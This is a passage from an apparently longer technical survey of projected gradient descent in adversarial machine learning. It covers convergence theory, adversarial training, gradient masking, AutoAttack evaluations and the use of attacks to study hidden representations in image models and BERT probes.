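Mathematicians had studied gradient steps with projection since the 1960s. Yu (2021), in the University of Waterloo lecture notes *Projected Gradient*, credits the algorithm to Goldstein in 1964 and to Levitin and Polyak in 1966. Bubeck (2015), in *Convex Optimization*, analyses it for minimising a convex function over a convex set. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of such a function is also a global one. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, as ε-balls do.

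Each round has two parts:

yₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η gₜ
xₜ₊₁ = Π(yₜ₊₁)

Here η is the step size and gₜ is a subgradient. Where f is smooth, the subgradient is the gradient. At a kink, it is any slope whose line touches the graph there and never rises above it. The projection Π(y) is the point of the allowed set closest to y in straight-line distance.

Yu shows that for an L∞ limit, projection amounts to clipping each coordinate, because the squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate and each term can be minimised separately. Kurakin's clipping rule is therefore an exact projection, even when the pixel range cuts off part of the cube, because the remaining region is still a box. For an L2 limit, projection shortens a perturbation that is longer than ε to length ε and keeps its direction.

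A method that never leaves the set can get stuck where stepping outside and projecting back would make progress. Yu gives the example of minimising ½(w₁² + w₂²) on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where the answer is (½, ½). At (1, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), so a gradient descent step of any size leaves the segment, and a method that could not leave it would stay at (1, 0). With η = 0.5, the step goes to (0.5, 0), and projection returns it to the segment at (0.75, 0.25). The next round gives (0.625, 0.375), and the points continue to approach (½, ½).

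The convergence proof depends on a simple property of projection onto a convex set: it never moves a point farther from any member of the set, including the minimum x*. Suppose the start is within a distance R of x* and no slope is steeper than G. Expanding the squared distance after one step and using convexity gives

‖xₛ₊₁ − x*‖² ≤ ‖xₛ − x*‖² − 2η( f(xₛ) − f(x*) ) + η²G²

While f(xₛ) is well above the minimum, the middle term is large and the point must move closer to x*. Adding these inequalities over t steps, and noting that a squared distance cannot be negative, shows that the average excess over the minimum is at most R²/(2ηt) + ηG²/2. A large η makes the first part small and the second part large. The best compromise is η = R/(G√t), for which the total is

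RG/√t

This is the main theorem in *Convex Optimization* for functions that may have kinks, and the bound applies to f at the average of the points visited. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps. The formula does not include the number of coordinates n, but R can depend on n, and for an ε-cube it grows with √n. If the gradient also varies smoothly, a fixed step size gives an error proportional to 1/t. Bubeck adds that "descent" is slightly the wrong word for functions with kinks, because optimisation researchers reserve it for methods in which f never rises from one step to the next.

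In later work on hidden states, Davies and colleagues cite two sources for PGD. Bubeck's monograph covers the general algorithm, and the paper by Mądry and colleagues made it a standard attack on neural networks. In the main text of their paper on reliability, Canby and colleagues credit only Mądry's group, and so do Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*.

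### Which guarantees an attack loses

Citing Bubeck might suggest that his convergence rates apply to the attack. In general they don't, for two separate reasons.

The first is the shape of the loss. An untargeted attack maximises the loss, which is the same as minimising its negative, so the theorem would apply only if the loss were concave in the input, curving downwards everywhere. The loss of a deep network is not concave, and following the gradient uphill may lead to a local maximum that is lower than the highest one. Take L(v) = 3v³ − v with v between −1 and 1. The slope at 0 is −1, so an attack that starts there moves left and settles at v = −⅓, where L is about 0.22. The maximum is 2, at v = 1. Only starting points above ⅓ lead there, and they make up a third of the interval, so a single random start has a one in three chance of finding the maximum and ten starts have a 98% chance.

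For smooth functions that are not convex, Yu gives a weaker guarantee. With a small enough step size, the moves shrink towards zero and the method approaches a stationary point, where another projected step would change nothing. That point may not be the best one, or even close to it.

Bubeck's theorem does apply to a targeted attack on a linear probe if the attack follows the gradient itself rather than its sign. Such an attack minimises the cross-entropy for the target label, which is a convex function of a linear probe's input. The theorem does not apply to nonlinear probes.

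The other reason is that the usual attack uses only the signs of the gradient. Near an optimum, a smooth function's gradient shrinks, and an ordinary gradient step shrinks with it. A sign step still moves each coordinate by the full α, so the attack can keep stepping back and forth across a peak.

A function of two variables shows both the benefit of repeated steps and this flaw. Let L(u, v) = u + 3v − 4v², starting from (0, 0) with ε = 1. The gradient is (1, 3 − 8v), which is (1, 3) at the start, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a rise of 4, but the true value is 1 + 3 − 4 = 0, the same as at the start. The slope in v becomes negative beyond v = 0.375, and the single step overshoots that point.

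PGD with sign steps of size 0.25 checks the slope again at every point:

| Step | Point (u, v) | L | Slope in v at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | −1 |
| 5 | (1, 0.25) | 1.5 | 1 |

Step five would take u to 1.25, but the projection clips it back to 1. The maximum within the limit is 1.5625, at (1, 0.375). The attack never reaches it because v keeps alternating between 0.25 and 0.5.

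Because this L is concave, the remaining gap comes only from using the signs. Projected steps along the gradient itself, with the step size of 1/8 from Bubeck's theorem for smooth functions, bring v to 0.375 on the first step and u to 1 on the eighth. In practice, an attacker can use a smaller α or keep the best point found so far. A gap of 4% rarely matters when the aim is only to change a label.

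### Mądry and colleagues' attack

Mądry and colleagues put projected gradient descent at the centre of a general account of attack and defence. The account was built on their min-max objective, in which the attack is the inner problem and training is the outer one. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. The objective appealed to neural network researchers because a small value rules out every attack within the limit, including ones not yet invented, whereas earlier defences had typically addressed particular known attacks.

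Their attack begins at a random point in the ε-cube around x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Apart from the random start, this is Kurakin's update. Mądry and colleagues credit the multi-step attack to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers as the photograph experiment. Mądry and colleagues say they use signs because this makes the step size easier to choose. The formula printed in their paper takes the gradient at the original x every time. That must be a slip, since the steps would then all go in the same direction and end at the same corner as FGSM.

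Earlier researchers had assumed that the loss was too irregular to maximise and had used the linear approximation instead. To test whether the inner problem could be solved, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a few test images, using 100,000 random starting points for each. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. The final values for each image were close together, and no run ended far above the rest.

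However, the runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the cube, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them. Some of the perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them. The loss therefore seems to have many separate peaks of almost equal height.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a universal "first-order adversary", meaning that no other attack that relies only on gradients will find a much higher loss. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand all such attacks. Results on their main CIFAR-10 network gave some support for this. Its accuracy was 46.8% under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss function and 45.8% under PGD with the standard loss.

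The restarts are good evidence that running PGD again would gain little on the networks tested. They are weaker evidence about other methods, because all 100,000 runs used the same loss and the same kind of step, so whatever causes one run to miss a stronger attack could affect them all. Mądry and colleagues conceded that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

The starting point made some difference even in their own results. Their MNIST network still classified 93.2% of digits correctly after one run of 40 steps, and 90.4% after the worst of 20 runs for each digit. Part of the reason may be that 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the cube for ε = 0.3 is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near one limit cannot reach the other. A pixel can cross the full width in 100 steps, and 20 runs of that length lowered accuracy to 89.3%.

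### Danskin's theorem and the outer problem

Training a network this way requires the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights, but the worst perturbation also changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, makes it possible to ignore this second effect if a single perturbation δ* gives the highest loss. The gradient of the worst-case loss is then the gradient of the loss with δ* held fixed.

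For example, suppose the loss is θδ − ½δ², where θ is the only weight and δ is the perturbation. The loss is largest at δ = θ, where it equals ½θ², and the slope of this maximum with respect to θ is θ. If δ is held fixed instead, the slope of the loss with respect to θ is δ, which also equals θ at the worst perturbation.

Each training step runs PGD on the current images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. Goodfellow and colleagues had done something similar with FGSM, but they also trained on the original images. Mądry and colleagues used only the perturbed ones.

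The theorem's conditions do not quite hold, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes a loss whose gradient varies continuously with the weights, but rectified linear units have kinks. They argue that training will almost never land exactly on one. The theorem also assumes that the attack finds the true maximum, whereas PGD finds a local one. They answer that one can apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. This argument is fair, but it shows only that the update makes the network more resistant to the perturbation PGD found, which may not be the worst one.

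Stepping against the gradient at a worst perturbation can also fail to lower the worst-case loss when several perturbations tie for worst, although Mądry and colleagues infer from the theorem that a step at any of them lowers it. Suppose the loss is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst case is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is equally bad. If the attack returns δ = 1, the update lowers θ below zero, and |θ| goes up. Near-ties are to be expected in a real network, where the loss has many separate peaks of nearly equal height. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

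### Training results and network size

The CIFAR-10 results show how strongly accuracy depends on the attack used in training. The table gives the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' larger network with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. PGD took steps of size 2, and training used seven steps.

| Training images | Unaltered test images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
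| Altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images better than unaltered ones, but it misclassified every PGD image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already seen higher accuracy on FGSM images than on unaltered ones with ImageNet, and named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and its perturbations are so regular that a network can learn to identify the label from them, which raises its accuracy without making it much more robust.

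Mądry and colleagues give another warning about evaluations that use only FGSM. Uri Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixels between 0 and 1. But an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that accurate. FGSM's single step had failed to find this attack.

Resisting PGD also takes a larger network. A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the cubes around them, and a boundary that goes around every cube has to bend more. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a network with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn the digits from ordinary images, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every digit. Larger ones learned both to classify the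 digits and to resist the attack. Extra size added less resistance in the larger networks used on CIFAR-10, where widening the layers tenfold raised the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% on unaltered images, but only from 43.7% to 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

For MNIST, the final network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack, at ε = 0.3. A network with ordinary training scored 99.2% on unaltered digits and 6.4% against a single FGSM step. The final network's results were the best of their time against such a broad set of attacks, but they are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a group of attacks that includes a self-tuning version of PGD.

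The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so it compared each pixel with a threshold. A dark pixel that stays below the threshold after the largest allowed change has no effect on the rest of the network. This thresholding suits digits, which are nearly all black or white, but it depends on the size of the change, and accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image, so thresholding was evidently only part of what the training had produced.

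They also found that PGD examples can transfer well between networks, which complicates the conclusion from the photographs. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* had reported that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well than single-step ones. Mądry and colleagues trained two copies of their smaller CIFAR-10 network on ordinary images from different random starting weights, and attacked one copy with examples made on the other. Its accuracy was 32.9% on the transferred FGSM examples and 6.6% on the transferred PGD examples, compared with 27.5% on FGSM examples made on the attacked network itself. The two copies had the same architecture and training method, which Mądry and colleagues considered the most favourable conditions for transfer, but a probe and the later layers of a language model share neither.

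## 2017 to 2026: when gradient attacks fail, and why one step often works

### Gradient masking

When an attack finds no adversarial example, there may be none within the limit, or the search may have missed one. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images looked robust until they ran PGD on it. A common cause of such misses is gradient masking, where adversarial examples lie near the input but the gradient does not lead to them.

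Simply rescaling a model's weights can mask its gradients. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a score of 2, which means a probability of 0.88. The input gradient is −(1 − p)w, or −0.12w. Now multiply the weights and the constant by 100. The boundary between the classes doesn't move, so every input keeps its label and every adversarial example is as close as before. But the score is now 200, and 1 − p is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that most networks use, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves the input, and the model's accuracy under attack equals its ordinary accuracy.

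Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, audited nine defences that ICLR, a machine learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven depended on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's own design makes the gradient useless. They found a way round each of the designs:

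- Some defences clean up the image with an operation that has no usable slope. Since the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can run the operation as usual but treat its slope as 1 when computing the gradient.
- Some change the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient from a single run is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some pass the image through a long optimisation loop, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, which removes the need to compute a gradient through it.

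Accuracy under these attacks fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the seventh. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the designers had also proposed adding. PGD training, also among the nine defences, showed no sign of gradient masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The audit also produced a list of five warning signs. Masking is likely if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. The other two signs show that something is wrong with the attack: a larger ε doesn't make it succeed more often, or it doesn't succeed every time when ε has no limit.

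Researchers soon began to assume that a defence was free of masking if it showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that some masked models pass all five checks. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network can also develop masked gradients during training, without anyone designing it to. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, studied how this happens with FGSM training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, varying only the starting point and size of the single step. They tested each version with a strong PGD attack of 50 steps and ten random restarts.

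| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The random start made one-step training nearly as effective as PGD training, in 12 minutes instead of 69. The two versions that scored zero had each become fairly robust, then lost all robustness within a couple of passes through the data, even on their training images. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. It doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy or in accuracy on FGSM images, which keeps improving. They detected it by running a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of training images after each pass.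 Stopping at the first sudden drop left the plain FGSM version with 38.9% accuracy under attack.

They attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training attacks. A plain FGSM step moves every coordinate by exactly ε, up or down, so the network learns to resist only changes of that size. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, many of the successful changes were smaller than ε.

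*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, also from 2020, instead attributes the benefit of a random start to the shorter perturbation, over which the linear approximation holds better. If a coordinate starts at random between −ε and ε and moves by ε, it ends at the limit half the time and otherwise somewhere between 0 and the limit. The whole perturbation is then about 18% shorter than a plain FGSM step. With a step of 2ε, every coordinate reaches the limit wherever it started, so the perturbation is as long as a plain FGSM step. This fits the zero in the table for steps of 16/255. The lack-of-variety account fits it equally well, because those perturbations also contain only changes of size ε.

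Later experiments suggest that the random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start moved the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without a random start produced a robust network if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. That paper concludes that the ability to recover from a collapse matters more than the starting point.

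One-step training works as long as ε is small enough for a single step to find something close to the worst perturbation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack tests on a larger CIFAR-10 network. Plain FGSM training gave 74.7% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 and 61.6% at 4/255, both better than training with a random start, but 0% at 8/255. With a random start, robust accuracy was 35.8% at 8/255 and 0% at 10/255. Two newer one-step methods still reached 22.5% and 25.9% at 10/255.

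### AutoAttack

By 2020, most researchers tested defences with PGD, and the result depended on settings they chose, such as the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it goes. The first steps have size 2ε, the full width of the ε-cube, and each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. In a 100-step run, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if it didn't halve the step size at the previous checkpoint and the best loss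 has not improved since then. After halving, it resumes the search from the best point found so far.

This rule fixes the two-variable example from the previous section, where PGD kept stepping back and forth across the maximum at v = 0.375. Halving the step from 0.25 to 0.125 lets PGD reach the maximum in one step.

The two versions of Auto-PGD use different loss functions. One uses cross-entropy, whose gradient disappears when the model is very confident, as in the example of the enlarged weights. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the raw scores:

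DLR = −(Z_y − Z_other) / (Z₁ − Z₃)

Z_y is the score for the correct class, Z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and Z₁ and Z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. The DLR is positive when the model gives a wrong label. For scores of 10, 6 and 2, with the first class correct, the DLR is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so rescaling the scores cannot make the gradient vanish. The score difference that Carlini and Wagner used would go from −4 to −400. AutoAttack aims a targeted version of the DLR at nine wrong classes in turn.

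The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic choice of step size. Across 43 networks, the best version of PGD with a fixed step size left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD reduced this to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the untargeted DLR loss. The difference was much larger on one defended CIFAR-10 network, which was still 89.5% accurate under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but got every image wrong under the targeted DLR version.

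The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. It changes square patches of the image at random, checks only the model's output scores, and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to an error. On one defended network, FAB failed on every image, Auto-PGD left 32.3% accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.4%. Square Attack also left the lowest or joint lowest accuracy on all nine MNIST networks.

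Random search can also fail. In a test on a face-recognition network in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), accuracy was 88.8% under Square Attack, which uses random search, 0.9% under Auto-PGD and 0% under the full set of attacks. Researchers combine different attacks because a defence that stops one often does little against another.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers on defences. They measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one network. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the published figure was 0.03 points lower and came from an attack with 180 restarts, which took far more computation. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell by only three points, to 44.0%.

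### The best robust accuracy so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 CIFAR-10 networks listed there for ε = 8/255. The most robust one classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% of unaltered images. The best ordinary network classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, about six points more.

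The record for robust accuracy comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). They took an adversarially trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy and added a filter at each of its activation functions. If an internal value is close to its average over the training images, the filter replaces it with the average, which erases small disturbances. The filter's slope is zero in that range, so it also masks the gradient, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They report that most of the gain remained under attacks that don't use gradients or attacks designed around the filter. Gradient masking could account for at most 1.6 points of the result, because the network had the rest of its robustness before the filter was added. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that a vision transformer,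 a different type of network, reached 74.97% without the filter.

All these figures are upper limits, since a better attack can only lower them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how far they can fall. This defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes a prediction from each of several layers and combines the predictions with a special voting rule. The CIFAR-10 version kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have been remarkable for a network with no adversarial training.

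Zhang and colleagues reduced this accuracy to 54.0% just by running ordinary PGD for 500 steps. They then replaced the voting rule with a plain average, made adversarial examples for that simpler model and tried them on the original, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. None of the techniques were new, but the most effective ones had to be tailored to the particular defence, which is impossible with a fixed set of attacks.

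### One step on a random network

So a single step can miss adversarial examples that other attacks find, and yet it fools most ordinary networks much of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to the networks' near-linear behaviour. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved a version of that explanation for networks with random weights. Their network has d inputs, k neurons and one output:

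f(x) = (1/√k) · [ a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x) ]

The function ψ is the neuron's nonlinearity, such as a rectified linear unit. Each weight vector wⱼ is random with a length of about 1, and each aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The input has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1.

With high probability, the output f(x) is about 1 in size, and one gradient step of length about 1 in the direction that brings f towards zero changes the output's sign. When d = 10,000, the input has length 100, so the step changes it by only about 1%.

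The proof requires that the output is small, that the gradient is not small, and that the gradient barely changes along the step. The first two conditions follow from averaging over many random neurons. Each product wⱼ·x behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the random signs aⱼ make the neurons' contributions largely cancel. For rectified linear units, the output and the length of the gradient are both typically around 0.7. If f were exactly linear, the nearest point where it equals zero would therefore be about 0.7/0.7 = 1 away.

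Suppose a step along the gradient would change the output by η if f were linear. Curvature makes the actual change differ from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length. For example, if f(x) = 0.7 and η = −1.4, the linear prediction is −0.7. If the gradient changes by no more than 10%, the error is at most 0.14, so the new output is between −0.84 and −0.56 and its sign has changed.

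The gradient is this stable because a small step switches few units on or off. A rectified linear unit contributes to the gradient only when wⱼ·x is positive, so the gradient changes only when some units switch. A step of length 1 changes wⱼ·x by about 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d = 10,000. Only units whose value was already about that close to zero can switch, and about one in 300 units does.

That estimate assumes the step is chosen independently of the weights, but the gradient depends on them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore prove that the gradient is stable for every step up to a given length. They cover the ball of possible steps with a very fine grid, bound the change in the gradient at each grid point, and show that the bound is unlikely to fail at any of them. Between neighbouring grid points, at most about 4d units can switch. This has little effect if the network has many more units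 than inputs, but not so many that their number grows exponentially with a power of d. If ψ is smooth, the gradient cannot jump, and the proof also covers narrower networks.

Their experiments agree with the theorem. For 100 random networks of each size and 100 random inputs per network, they looked for a step along the gradient that would change the sign of the output. They found one in every case once d and k were larger than about 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers gave the same result, but had to be larger to reach 100%.

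The theorem's step follows the gradient itself, whereas FGSM follows its sign. For a random network the difference is small, because the gradient's coordinates are spread like draws from a normal distribution. If the function is nearly linear, a sign step achieves about 80% of the change that a gradient step of the same L2 length does, so it must be about 25% longer to match it. With d = 10,000, the longer step moves each coordinate by about 0.0125. In a trained network, the function may be much steeper along a few coordinates than along the rest. A sign step would then achieve much less than a gradient step of the same length, because it moves every coordinate equally.

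### Other networks, and a different explanation

Amit Daniely and Hadas Schacham had proved a related result in 2020, for networks with far fewer neurons than inputs and an attack that takes several gradient steps. They conjectured that the size restriction was unnecessary, and the theorem on rectified linear units confirms this for most larger sizes. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the theorem to any fixed number of layers, provided no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others. The perturbation's size relative to the input still shrinks as 1/√d, but the bound on it grows exponentially with the number of layers.

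Bartlett and colleagues also proved that some restriction on depth is necessary. If the number of layers grows fast enough with d, a random network gives almost the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples.

Bubeck, Yin Tat Lee, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn had earlier proposed a very different explanation in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018). They constructed a two-class task that has a robust classifier, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find it. An ordinary linear classifier is easy to learn but not robust. They proved that no efficient algorithm in a broad family, those that learn from averages over the data, can find a robust one. On this account, a network may be vulnerable because a robust solution exists but takes too much computation to find.

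The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns untrained networks and the other concerns what training can achieve. Neither explains why a particular trained network is vulnerable. The theorems on random networks assume that the weights are independent of the input, which keeps the output near 1 while the input's length grows as √d. Training removes that independence. Tanay and Griffin objected to the linear explanation on the grounds that the score grew along with the attack's effect, which can happen when weights line up with the data. Bartlett and colleagues list whether trained networks stay nearly linear as an open problem.

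Experiments suggest that they do over short distances. The 2025 results on one-step training fit this, since the collapse came only at the larger values of ε. At ε = 8/255, a single step fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues on most images, but it failed on nearly a third of the images where twenty PGD steps succeeded. The theorem implies that this share is close to zero for a random network of any reasonable size.

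### When an attack on a probe finds nothing

A null result is just as suspect when researchers use attacks to study hidden states. Suppose a researcher attacks a probe to make the hidden state for "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" encode a plural subject, and BERT still predicts "locks". If the attack did not change the probe's output, the result is not evidence about whether BERT uses grammatical number.

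A failed attack on a linear two-class probe can be checked exactly. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the score can drop by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the smallest ε that can change the probe's answer is the score divided by ‖w‖₁. The three-input model from the earlier sections had a score of 1.39 and weights (2, −1, 0.5), so ‖w‖₁ = 3.5 and the smallest ε is just under 0.4. The attack with ε = 0.1 could therefore never have changed the label, while an attack with ε = 0.4 should always change it. If that attack fails, it is faulty, most likely because the probe's confidence is so high that the gradient has rounded to zero. Using the gradient of the score instead of the cross-entropy loss avoids this.

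Nonlinear probes have no such formula, and AutoAttack can't simply be applied to them unchanged. Its DLR loss needs a third-highest score, which a probe that chooses between singular and plural doesn't have. Square Attack changes patches of neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring coordinates in a hidden state have no special relation to each other. The researcher can still use several random starts, compare the result with a random search, and raise ε to see whether the attack eventually changes every label.

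Zhang and colleagues also used a more direct test, devised by Zimmermann and colleagues. The tester retrains only the network's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. If the attack finds nothing for an input, it has missed an example that exists. The original evaluation of the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence passed this test only 60% of the time. That was reason to doubt the evaluation's figures even before anyone built a stronger attack. A researcher could run the same test on a nonlinear probe.

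Attacks can also appear to succeed when they have failed. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's limit from the previous attack's result instead of from the original image. As a result, some perturbations were ten times as large as the rules allowed, and the defence looked even weaker than it was. For the corrected version, they saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program. Nobody can see when an edit to a hidden state is too large, so the same mistake there could lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that BERT had used the subject's number.

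## 2015 to 2026: attacks used to study what image models and small networks represent

Most researchers used attacks to measure robustness, but a few used them to study what networks represent. A successful attack shows that some change to the input or a hidden state changes the output. Showing that a network uses a particular property is harder, because researchers have to know that the attack changed that property and little else.

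### Giving one image another image's hidden state

In work first posted online in November 2015, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked a hidden state instead of a label. They took a source image s and a guide image g, such as a car and a dog, and changed the source until its hidden state at a chosen layer resembled the guide's:

minimise ‖h(x′) − h(g)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − s‖∞ < ε

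Here h(x) is the vector the network computes for the image x at that layer. An ε of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale was usually enough, and the altered image showed no visible trace of the guide.

The main tests used Caffenet, a photograph classifier much like AlexNet, and compared hidden states at the layer of 4,096 numbers just before the class scores. At ε = 10, the attack removed about 88% of the distance between the source image's hidden state and the guide image's. The altered image's hidden state was often closer to the guide's than that of any real image. In a test on 100 pairs, the network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's. Hidden states can therefore differ greatly between images that look the same to a person and be nearly identical for images that look nothing alike.

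Attacks on the label disturb the network less. Sabour and colleagues took the units that were active for at least one of the source and altered images, and measured the share that were active for both. In the layer before the class scores, this share was 12% for their attack and 39% for the label attack of Szegedy and colleagues. In the third convolutional layer, the shares were 60% and 85%.

They also tested Goodfellow's linear explanation by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the source image and solving the same problem. The resulting images kept at least 80% of the original distance to the guide. This is evidence against the linear explanation for attacks of this kind. It is weaker evidence against that explanation for attacks on labels, because crossing one boundary takes a much less precise change than matching 4,096 numbers.

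The most important control for interpreting this result repeated the attack on networks with random weights. The attack again removed 88% of the distance between the hidden states with one kind of random weights, and 74% with another. An untrained network has learned nothing about cars or dogs, so being able to move one hidden state onto another reveals little about what a network learned in training. The attack shows that the hidden state is sensitive to changes in the input, but not that the network uses what the state represents. It also replaces the whole vector at once, so it can't show which part of the vector led to the label "dog".

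In a supplementary test reported by 2016, Sabour and colleagues used a single FGSM step to change an image's pixels so that its hidden state moved towards the guide image's. The resulting hidden states were less typical of real images near the guide than those from the full search.

### A classifier trained on latent vectors

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, attacked a variational autoencoder, a model with two parts. Its encoder compresses an image into a short latent vector z, and its decoder turns z back into an image. They wanted to show that someone who shares pictures as latent vectors could unknowingly send a different picture from the one on the screen. One of their three attacks worked like this:

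1. Freeze the trained autoencoder and train a separate classifier to predict the digit from z. For MNIST, z had 50 numbers, and the classifier was 98.05% accurate on validation digits.
2. Choose a target digit and search for a small change to the image that makes the classifier assign that digit to the new z. The gradient runs from the classifier's loss back through the encoder to the pixels.
3. Pass the new z to the decoder and look at the image it produces.

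Davies and colleagues later modelled their method for language models on this attack. The third step makes the attack useful for studying representations because the decoder was trained without the classifier, so its output is a separate check on whether z now encodes the target digit.

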